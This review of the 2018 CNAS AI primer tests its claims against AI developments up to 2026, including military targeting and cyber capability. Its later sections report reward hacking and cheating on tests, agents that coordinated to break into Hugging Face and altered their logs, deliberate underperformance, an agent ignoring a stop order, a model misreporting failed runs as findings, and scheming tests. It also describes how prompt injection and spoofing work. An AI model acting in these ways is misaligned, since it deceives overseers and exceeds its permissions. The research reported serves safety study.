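# The CNAS primer "Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know" (2018)

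## The report, its authors and the state of AI in 2018

*Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know* (2018) introduces artificial intelligence (AI) to officials and analysts who work on national security. Paul Scharre and Michael C. Horowitz wrote it, and Robert O. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, wrote a preface. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, D.C., published it on 19 June 2018. It explains what the term AI means, how machines learn from data, what they could do in mid-2018 and how they fail. CNAS published two companion reports in July. *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), the applications report, covers the uses of AI in defense, intelligence and related fields, and its effects on jobs and politics. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the competition report,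 covers rivalry between states.

Scharre and Horowitz open the primer by comparing AI to the industrial revolutions. Steam, electricity and the internal combustion engine made it possible to build special-purpose machines that took over particular kinds of physical work, and they say AI does the same for particular kinds of mental work. They call this process "cognitization", by analogy with industrialization, and expect it to take decades. They also warn the security community against preparing only for direct uses of AI, because industrialization changed which resources mattered and which countries were strong, as well as how armies fought.

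### The authors and the series

Scharre told TIME that he became interested in military robots in 2007, when his Army Ranger unit came across a roadside bomb in Iraq and the disposal team sent a small robot to defuse it. He later worked at the Pentagon and, according to his CNAS biography, led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's first policy on autonomy in weapon systems. He left for CNAS in 2013 and by 2018 ran its technology and national security program.

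Horowitz was a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and an adjunct fellow at CNAS. His earlier book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, is about how cost and organization affect which states adopt new methods of fighting. He joined the Defense Department in 2022 and was deputy assistant secretary for force development and emerging capabilities from July 2023 to August 2024. Moves between CNAS and government are common. Two former officials, Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, founded CNAS in 2007, and the Obama administration hired several of its staff. Its donors include the US government and defense contractors such as Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin.

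The primer also served as a background paper for the task force on AI and national security that CNAS had launched on 15 March 2018, with Work and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University as co-chairs and Scharre as executive director. Work writes in the preface that the primer gives the task force its "intellectual vector". He says its members would consider how to keep the US lead in AI research, help the federal government use AI, make sure that security uses are safe and responsible, and prepare for malicious uses. At the launch briefing, Work gave the group 18 months and already favored a national AI agency (CNAS, *Transcript*, 2018). The people who wrote the primer were therefore also running a policy effort with some answers in mind, though little of that shows in the text, which ends with a single recommendation for more federal investment in AI safety.

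In his preface, Work promises an explanation of the language and ideas of AI, a survey of its security applications, a discussion of strategic competition, and an account of the indirect effects on global security. The primer contains only the explanation, and its companions cover the rest.

| Report | Date | Authors | Subjects from Work's preface |
|---|---|---|---|
| The primer | 19 June 2018 | Scharre and Horowitz | Language and ideas of AI |
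| The applications report | 10 July 2018 | Horowitz, Scharre, Gregory C. Allen, Kara Frederick, Anthony Cho and Edoardo Saravalle | Security applications; indirect effects |
| The competition report | 25 July 2018 | Horowitz, Elsa Kania, Allen and Scharre | Strategic competition |

CNAS probably cut one long manuscript into three. In the competition report, for instance, the authors refer readers to safety concerns "outlined in a previous section", and the only section that fits is in the primer. Someone who reads only the primer will therefore miss nearly everything the group wrote about warfare and China, as well as the eleven recommendations at the end of the series.

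### How machines learn

Scharre and Horowitz define AI as the field of study devoted to making machines intelligent. They define intelligence as a system's ability to find the best course of action toward its goals in a wide range of environments. A program that is unbeatable at one game but useless at everything else is not very intelligent by this definition.

Early AI programs, known as expert systems, followed rules that people had written. In machine learning, programmers instead set a goal, and the system adjusts its behavior to better meet it. The primer sorts machine learning methods by the kind of information that guides this adjustment.

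In supervised learning, a system learns from examples labeled with the right answers. The primer illustrates this with apples and tomatoes. Both are round, red and shiny with a green stem on top, and a programmer would struggle to write a rule that separates them, though a young child sees the difference at once. Given enough images labeled "apple" or "tomato", a system can learn the subtle patterns that distinguish the two and then sort unlabeled images. This takes many examples. ImageNet, which researchers commonly used to train such systems, had more than 14 million labeled images.

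In unsupervised learning, the system groups unlabeled data by whatever patterns it finds. A bank might use it to cluster transactions by time, amount and sender, then check any that fall outside every cluster for possible fraud.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and learns from feedback on the results, much as a person learns from touching a hot stove. Programs learned to play Atari video games this way. The score was the feedback, and moves that tended to raise it became more frequent.

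Neural networks can learn in any of these ways. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, loosely modeled on neurons. In image recognition, the first layer receives the pixel values, signals pass from layer to layer, and the last layer produces a label. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the network produces the right outputs. "Deep" learning uses networks with several layers between input and output, in some cases more than 150. Researchers can also train two networks together, with one producing fake images and the other trying to tell them from real ones, so that both improve. This arrangement, called a generative adversarial network, was used to make many of the realistic forgeries that worried the authors.

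Not all AI in 2018 learned from data. Scharre and Horowitz cite Libratus, which beat top poker players in 2017 and which they class as computational game theory. (Their list of alternatives to machine learning also includes neural networks, which must be a slip, since they have just presented neural networks as a way of doing it.)

### The evidence that AI was narrow

In the primer, a narrow system is one with expertise in a single domain. The authors contrast it with a parent who makes coffee, takes a call from work and then puts shoes on a toddler. They write that machines lacked that flexibility "at least for now", and their best evidence is a program that at first looks like a counterexample.

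AlphaZero, which Google's AI company DeepMind announced in December 2017, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains the method. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses both to look ahead and choose a move. The program plays against itself, starting from random play and knowing only the rules. Training then adjusts the network's weights to bring its estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. At chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training and later lost none of 100 games against it. The primer mentions the four hours but not the 5,000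 specialized chips DeepMind used to generate the practice games.

Silver and colleagues used the same learning procedure, the same network design and almost all the same settings for the three games. But they trained a separate copy for each game, so the shogi copy didn't benefit from what the chess copy had learned. The primer uses "algorithm" a little loosely, to mean both the learning procedure, which worked on all three games, and the trained player it produces, which could play only one.

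If the chess-playing system had then been trained on shogi, it would probably have lost its ability to play chess. AI systems of the time often became unable to do one task when they were trained on another, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that training on the second task changes the weights that the first depended on. They trained a network on ten Atari games in alternation, for long stretches at a time. With ordinary training it never learned to play more than one, and its total score stayed below 1 on a scale where 10 means human level at every game.

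They also found a partial remedy, which adds a penalty for moving each weight away from its old value while the network learns a new task. The penalty grows with the square of the distance and is larger for weights that mattered more to the earlier task, so the network learns mostly by changing the less important weights. With this and a few other changes, including a small number of settings specific to each game, the network learned several of the games. The limitation that Scharre and Horowitz describe was real in 2018, but researchers had been making progress on it for at least 18 months.

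A simpler way to avoid forgetting, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues also mention, is to mix all the tasks together during training, so that the weights settle on values that work for every task. DeepMind used this method for the system that the primer cites as a sign of progress, a single network for 30 tasks, from February 2018. Scharre and Horowitz write that it learned "new tasks without forgetting others", which suggests that the tasks came one after another. But Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) report in *IMPALA* that they trained it on all 30 at once, so the result is little evidence of whether a network can keep old skills while it learns new ones.

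The 30-task experiment gives more evidence about transfer, meaning that practice at one task helps with another. The tasks, including mazes, laser tag and following written instructions, all take place in one simulated 3D environment. The shared network, trained on all 30, averaged 49.4 percent of human performance, with each task capped at 100 percent. Thirty specialist networks, each trained on a single task, averaged 44.5 percent. Part of that gap came from automatic tuning of the training settings, which Espeholt and colleagues used only for the shared network. Without it, the shared network scored 46.5 percent, so sharing alone added about two points. The language and laser tag tasks were among those that improved.

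The primer omits a less encouraging result from the same paper. Espeholt and colleagues also trained one network on 57 Atari games, which differ greatly in look and rules. It averaged 177 percent of human performance, while separate networks of the same kind, each trained on one game, averaged 958 percent. Transfer between related tasks was modest in early 2018, and sharing a network among unrelated tasks hurt performance more than it helped. On this evidence, the primer fairly described AI as narrow.

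### Where machine learning worked

Most of this evidence comes from games, which researchers liked partly because their difficulty is easy to quantify. Scharre and Horowitz write that checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and that researchers solved it in 2007 by working out the best move in every relevant one. They put Go at about 10^170 positions, far too many for that approach, so a Go program needs some other way to judge a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by studying 30 million human moves and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and beat the earlier program 100 games to none.

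The authors conclude from such cases that machine learning "can sometimes" match or exceed people at tasks that have a clear measure of better performance, a "sufficiently bounded space of possible options", and real or simulated training data. Go easily meets these conditions because its rules determine the winner and limit the moves, and a program can generate as many practice games as the computing budget allows. Some practical problems come close. DeepMind used machine learning to cut the energy used to cool Google's data centers by 40 percent, and a meter can measure energy use. War is a much poorer fit because, as the authors point out, militaries find it hard to simulate realistically.

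The report contains an error about how one of its example programs learned. In 2017 a program from the AI company OpenAI beat leading professionals at the one-against-one form of Dota 2, a fast computer game in which players act simultaneously and cannot see everything their opponent does. Scharre and Horowitz write that it learned as the first AlphaGo had, initially from human play and then by playing against itself. But OpenAI wrote in *Dota 2* (2017), its announcement of the result, that the program learned "from scratch by self-play" and did not imitate people. When OpenAI described the program's five-player successor, it wrote that both programs started from random settings and used no recordings of human games.

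The mistake may come from OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), a follow-up post that the primer quotes on the power of self-play. Near the end, OpenAI mentions that it has collected 5.8 million games by expert players, and that imitating them would be one way to start its later work on the full five-against-five game.

The true history supports the primer's rule better than the mistaken version does, because the program learned from simulated practice, without human examples. People also did a lot to make the task suitable. OpenAI rewarded the program for intermediate signs of success, such as its health in the game, as well as for winning, and limited it to a few dozen approved combinations of items to buy. On the Monday of the tournament week, a professional called Pajkatt beat it by making an unusual purchase, an early magic wand. OpenAI added that combination to the approved list, and by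 Thursday, after more training, the program was beating the best one-against-one player in the world.

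## Narrow AI and the ways it fails

Scharre and Horowitz base much of their case for caution on the narrowness of AI systems. They argue that a system with expertise in only one domain doesn't understand the wider setting in which it acts, so it can't detect when that setting has changed and its behavior no longer fits. It may then fail without warning, going from "super smart to super dumb in an instant", which is what they mean by brittleness. Since the machine may not detect the problem, a person has to supervise it and be ready to stop it.

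One of the primer's examples is Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Parents posted a video of it searching for adult content after a toddler had asked for a children's song. Small children pronounce words less clearly than adults, and the authors suggest that including more children's speech in the training data might have prevented the mistake. They think brittleness matters less in games, where the setting is constrained.

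The primer presents narrowness as a fact about the systems of 2018 and names progress toward general-purpose AI as a "key variable" in the field's future, without giving a date or odds. It does say that the AI revolution "will take decades to unfold", but that forecast is about the spread of AI through economies and governments, which it compares to the long development of computers since the first mainframes. The forecast could hold even if general-purpose systems arrived early. Scharre has kept to it, and in CNAS's essay *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (March 2026) he expects AI's transformation of warfare to take decades too. Still, the primer calls general systems "hypothetical", and an official reading it in 2018 could easily have concluded that they were also decades away.

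### General but uneven

By late 2026 it was no longer true that each AI system is expert in only one domain. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that year, fills out online forms, updates customer records, does research on the web, analyzes scientific data, builds websites and tests software. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model also scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a program has to explore and solve unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says in the announcement that the model beat the human baseline for efficient action on 96 percent of the levels. These results bear directly on the primer's claim that AI systems generally cannot adapt to novel circumstances. But the test consists of self-contained levels, so it is closer to a game than to a hospital or a battlefield.

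Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is similarly broad. In a review of the model, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that it has solved two open problems in theoretical physics. He also cites Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, who calls it "jagged AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence with uneven abilities. The unevenness shows up in results on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering.

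The best evidence for the primer's side comes from ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of the six met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

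An earlier round with older models shows more clearly what went wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score work by the share of items it satisfies on a grading sheet, and explain that they would hand over a task only at 100 percent. The leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. The models did better at clearly defined jobs such as coding than at those that call for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

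These tests show that a system which can attempt nearly anything in an office still falls short of a good employee, and they don't show that the models are narrow. The zero pass rate is also partly due to how Epoch chooses tasks. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that step.

But the botched experiment looks a lot like the failure that Scharre and Horowitz had in mind, because the system carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in the setup. Such a system is also harder to supervise than any in their report. Everyone knew that a chess program couldn't play shogi, but nobody knows beforehand which part of a general model's work will be bad, and the bad part is written as fluently as the rest. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye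 (2026) tested whether models could find a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain.

### Badly specified goals

Scharre and Horowitz distinguish two ways a goal can go wrong. The goal may leave out something that matters, so that the system does damage while pursuing it. They borrow the thought experiment of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. Or the system may satisfy the wording of the goal without doing what the designer wanted, which is called reward hacking. A program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle through targets that kept reappearing, because this scored more points than finishing the race. A Tetris program paused the game just before it would have lost. Another program deleted the files that held the correct answers to its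 test and received a perfect score.

The primer then describes a hypothetical network-defense system meant to keep out malware. The system might lock out the human users, because they introduce much of the malware, or take the computers offline.

None of the programs in these examples needed any concept of what was scoring them. Circling raised the score, so training reinforced circling. A language model, however, can have learned a lot about how developers train and test models, so it is worth checking whether it works out what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards and then does that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one that tries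 to do what its developer wants, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

The researchers therefore got the model to act as if the grader and some other party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted different things. For each preference they wanted to instill, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, describing a world in which the grader rewards one kind of behavior and the other party prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the model's behavior follows the grader's supposed preference in both copies, then beliefs about the grader are driving it. Stating the preference in a prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might recognize the statement as a test.

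At first they used preferences that hardly matter, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They also checked the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right one each time.

They then tested intermediate versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest and has to break that promise to complete its task. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. More training had made the model's honesty depend more on whether it expected honesty to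 be rewarded.

The size of the trend varied between tests, nearly all the tests involved coding, and OpenAI never released these versions of o3, so we can't tell from the experiment how often a finished product behaves this way. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence of cheating in a released model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Hiding this code is fairly similar to what the program that deleted its answer files did.

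Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports much higher rates of reward hacking, from 50 to 96 percent of runs by three leading open models. Goodfire sells tools for looking inside models. Its definition is broad and includes reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a memorized solution as typical cases. The rate would probably be lower by the primer's definition.

An incident in July 2026 resembles the primer's hypothetical network defender, except that the AI systems were attacking. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Goodfire, they were looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation, which is reward hacking. The break-in was also a side effect, and a much more serious one than a broken vase.

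### Unpredictable and unexplained behavior

The person who writes a chess program may be unable to predict its next move. Scharre and Horowitz point out that this is the purpose of such a program, and that unpredictability becomes a problem only when the system does something outside the range its users expect or want. They treat explaining a system's output as a separate difficulty. An image classifier may correctly identify a school bus without anyone being able to say which features it used, because what it has learned is stored in the strengths of its connections rather than in rules a person could read.

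Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a supervisor can read it, which nobody could do with the school bus classifier. But this written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives both findings as reasons to look inside the models instead.

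Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a full account of how a network works, by breaking it into parts that people can understand. In December 2026 it announced that it had moved toward work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and several co-authors, describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. So two of the best-known groups working on the problem that the primer called critical no longer aim to solve it completely.

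Researchers have made more progress on partial answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe part of its internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. A better reconstruction means the description must contain more information. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but hadn't mentioned it. The training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers check them by other means. Anthropic already uses similar tools to monitor models, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

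Some researchers still hope for a full account. The problem looked hopeless partly because single units in a network seemed to do several unrelated jobs, like a famous one in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread such cases. He blames flaws in that model's design and weak tools for studying it. He reports that after ordinary design improvements, at least 99 percent of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers have a much better starting point, but they would still have to explain how the things each unit responds to led the whole model to break a promise or attack a website.

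### Spoofing, poisoned data and hidden instructions

AI systems can fail through deliberate attack as well as by accident. The primer describes images, often meaningless noise to a person, that a neural network confidently mislabels. An attacker without access to the network can observe how it labels pictures, train a local imitation on those observations, design an image that fools the imitation, and use the same image on the original. Researchers had produced a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle, and had used a few black and white stickers to make a stop sign register as a 45-mile-per-hour sign. The primer's military example is a tank that a machine identifies as a school bus, or the reverse. It compares deceptive objects planted in advance to land mines.

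Data poisoning happens earlier, while the system is learning. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and in less than a day users had it repeating racist and anti-Semitic language.

The authors wrote in 2018 that researchers had no "workable solution" to spoofing despite a lot of work. Scharre's March 2026 essay for CNAS gives no sign that anyone has found one since. He still lists malicious inputs and poisoned training data among the threats to military AI, and he again uses the land mine comparison, this time for false data left where a system will find it. His view that the problem persists is an expert's judgment, since he cites no tests of current defenses that would show how bad it is.

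He also adds prompt injection, which was not a practical problem in 2018. A language model receives both its user's request and the material it is working on as text. If a web page contains a line telling the model to forward the user's mail, the model may treat it as an instruction. As with the turtle, the attacker only needs to control something the system will look at. But a fooled agent can act at once, with whatever access its user has given it, whereas a person or another program might catch a classifier's wrong label.

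### Accidents between machines, and with their users

Some of the primer's examples involve no attacker and little machine intelligence. In 2011 two automated sellers on Amazon, each adjusting its price in response to the other, drove the price of a biology textbook above $23 million. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million when its software made 4 million mistaken trades in 45 minutes. Scharre and Horowitz worry about military systems reacting to one another at such speeds, for instance in cyberspace. Financial regulators use "circuit breakers" as a partial remedy. These suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, and more than 1,200 tripped on one day in 2015.

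Unlike the pricing programs, which had no common plan, OpenAI's agents coordinated in the attack on Hugging Face. They used a shared message board that nobody had authorized, and the hack went on for several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The primer doesn't describe anything quite like this. It anticipates failures that arise when systems compete with each other, and a circuit breaker suits that case because a runaway price is easy to spot. Agents that cooperate on something their developer doesn't want may give no sign that is so easy to spot.

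Accidents can also begin when a person misunderstands the machine. The primer cites the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed everyone on board, and a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 with the car's automated driving switched on. It says people were quick to blame the operator in both cases, when the real fault lay in the communication between operator and system. Scharre's 2026 essay describes a less serious case with a different cause. A safety researcher at Meta watched an AI agent rapidly delete the contents of her inbox. She understood what it was doing and told it to stop, but it did not stop.

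### Why the list outlived its premise

Nearly every problem the primer lists for single-purpose systems has a counterpart in the general-purpose models of 2026. One reason is that Scharre and Horowitz attribute only brittleness to narrowness. They introduce the other problems as coming "in addition to" brittleness, and most have separate causes. Reward hacking comes from the gap between what designers can measure and what they want. Opacity comes from storing knowledge in connection strengths. Accidents between systems can happen wherever enough parts interact, and Scharre and Horowitz note that Knight Capital's software was simple by the standards of 2018.

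Developers have changed none of these conditions, and generality can make some of the problems worse. A program trained only on a boat race can find only the loopholes in that race. Højmark and colleagues argue that working out what the grader will reward helps in many training tasks, so they expect further training to strengthen the habit.

The largest gap in the primer's list is that it includes no system that misleads its own user, though it covers people who deceive machines and forgers who use machines to deceive people. Scharre and Horowitz thought AI systems too limited to tell a plausible story about why a person had acted in a certain way. By 2026 Scharre was warning that language models make things up and flatter their users, and that a military model might give analysts whatever confirms their existing view of the enemy. He also called "scheming", in which a model secretly works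 against its user or developer, a new kind of insider threat. He cited tests in which models had lied, attempted blackmail, deliberately underperformed and tried to copy themselves to avoid deletion.

Similar behavior has since appeared outside tests of honesty. Goodfire reports that models involved in the Hugging Face attack tried to alter the records of their own actions. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that had obtained the answers to a task without permission. The model submitted a deliberately worse solution, on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

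The primer's main safeguard is a human supervisor who steps in when a system begins to fail, but a supervisor can't do this if the model hides the failure. Scharre himself now doubts that people can keep up even with systems that don't hide their failures. As militaries delegate more, he writes, humans "will not be able to effectively supervise everything AI is doing".

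## Military use, cyberattack, forged media and jobs

Scharre and Horowitz expected that even responsible governments probably wouldn't wait for these weaknesses to be fixed before using AI. AI systems are powerful and bring many benefits, but attackers can exploit the way they learn, process data and make decisions. The primer calls this the capability-vulnerability tradeoff and says computers have it too. Data breaches have had serious consequences, but governments kept using computers because the advantages were "too great to ignore".

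Someone who accepts this prediction can still think that governments should wait. The primer advises policymakers only to know the risks and reduce them as far as possible. The applications report takes a clearer position, urging the US government to adopt AI tools rapidly and to have "red teams", which act as attackers, test them before deployment.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, advised more caution in a 2018 white paper for the defense community. It recommended that in the near future militaries keep machine learning out of target selection, fire control and most command and intelligence work, and use it instead for logistics, repairs and defensive cybersecurity. Scharre commented on the paper, and its list of technical problems overlaps heavily with the primer's, including the turtle and boat race examples, but EFF drew a different conclusion. It argued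 that financial markets and computer networks can generally recover from a chain of failures, whereas automated weapons reacting to one another could start or escalate a war by accident. This difference is a good reason not to treat the history of computers as a guide to what militaries should do. EFF also warned against systems in which people still make the decisions but an algorithm's recommendations shape them.

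### From drone video to targets in Iran

The applications report describes several military uses. Project Maven, a Pentagon program, already used neural networks to classify objects in drone video because analysts had more footage than they could watch. Most of the other uses were proposals. Two AI systems could practice against each other, one sending radio signals and the other jamming them, much as AlphaGo Zero practiced Go against itself. Generative adversarial networks could design camouflage and decoys, and simulated battles could produce new tactics. Commanders could let machines at the front react without waiting for human approval, and software could help officers follow the fighting and pass on orders. The authors worried that these uses might speed up combat and leave people with less control over it.

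Maven became central to the US war on Iran in 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites an intelligence official as saying that image recognition raised the number of targets from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

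The primer's prediction about this tradeoff therefore came true, with a kind of system it had treated as hypothetical. Kane and Chaudhry note that leading models invent answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions on one benchmark. The Pentagon nevertheless requires its staff to adopt new models within 30 days of release. It has also become less able to find their flaws. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. Scharre and Horowitz expected governments to accept known weaknesses, but did not predict that a government would cut back the testing used to find them.

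In trials by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time as of 2024, against 84 percent for human analysts. The trials measured only object recognition, which is one step in choosing a target, and people may have caught many of the errors, so the result doesn't mean that 40 percent of the strikes on Iran hit the wrong thing. The figures are also two years old, and no independent test shows whether the gap has changed since.

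The speed of targeting is also hard to interpret. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. The cut in testing staff doesn't prove that more mistakes followed, either. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who argue for more testing, say nobody knows how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct. They also caution against blaming AI for a US strike on an Iranian school that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. The evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases.

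More direct evidence of rushed review comes from Gaza. +972 Magazine reported that an Israeli system called Lavender flagged some 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers estimated its error rate at 10 percent, or about 3,700 people, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. If it is broadly right, a person approved each attack without having time to check it, as EFF had warned could happen.

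In both wars the speed came largely from software that advises people. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, recommend discussing such software separately from autonomous weapons, because objections to one often don't apply to the other. A common objection to advisory software is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation. The applications report identified the danger to human control, but it paid more attention to robots and swarms reacting faster than people can, and largely missed that the danger would first come through advisory software.

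### How far off is war at machine speed?

Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it "might take several decades" before the pace of war exceeds what people can follow. This already happens in limited cases. Since at least the 1980s, air and missile defenses have had automatic modes for attacks that leave no time for a human decision. Scharre expects this use of automation to grow because a military that decides faster puts pressure on its rivals to do the same, even if its decisions are worse. He sees no good wartime equivalent of the circuit breakers that financial markets use.

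The main example of the value of human judgment is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov knew the system was new, and he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. By contrast, the crews of US Patriot air defense batteries trusted their largely automatic system in 2003, and it shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

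Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, objected that a language model might know the context and reason as Petrov did. The objection is fair, but it would have made little sense in 2018, when AI systems lacked such general knowledge. A model that can reason about context may still fail to do so when it matters, as GPT-6 Astra did when it reported the failures of its own badly designed experiment as a finding.

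Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, gives more practical reasons to expect slow change. Most drones in Ukraine still need a skilled pilot, and some trail a fiber-optic cable so that the enemy can't jam the connection. He does cite an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. But small drones can't carry much computing power, and the best object-recognition models that run on them perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

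Other obstacles have little to do with the technology. In 2023 the Pentagon launched its Replicator program and promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, but it had delivered only hundreds by then. Officials involved blamed bureaucracy, including a requirement to use existing contracts. The United States also depends on China for drone batteries and rare earth minerals. Steckler builds partly on Horowitz's own theory that militaries adopt new technology only as fast as they can pay for it and reorganize around it.

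That theory complicates the expected tradeoff, in which governments accept vulnerability to gain capability. A military can want a capability, accept its risks and still fail to adopt it widely. Kane and Chaudhry add that soldiers bypass systems they don't trust. If so, better testing would make adoption faster as well as safer.

### Intelligence analysts

The applications report predicted that AI would take over routine tasks from intelligence analysts but would not replace them. The evidence from Maven is mostly consistent with this prediction. Steckler finds that US military AI still consists mainly of tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and the 2024 trials suggest why analysts remained necessary. But none of this evidence includes the number of analysts, so it can't show whether agencies now need fewer of them.

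The reason for the forecast has held up less well. The primer said that AI read poorly and lacked the common sense to interpret information, so analysts could concentrate on understanding the enemy. Language models can now summarize reports and answer questions about them, so analysts may keep their jobs but do less of the thinking. Intelligence officials have set a goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven, or one every 3.6 seconds, which leaves little time to understand the enemy unless many people share the work.

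### Lowering the bar for hackers

The applications report also predicted that AI would give individuals and small groups hacking abilities that had required a large company or a state. It mentioned "script kiddies", who can't write their own attack programs but can combine and run other people's code. The primer explains how this could happen through what it calls embedded expertise. Tax software lets people do work that would normally need an accountant, and an AI system could similarly let people break into a network without an expert hacker's skills.

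In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates two skills that an attacker needs. The first is finding a flaw in a program, and the second is writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something unauthorized.

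Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. On one simulated network, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

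The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organizations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on running them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked, learned of only one new minor flaw from the model.

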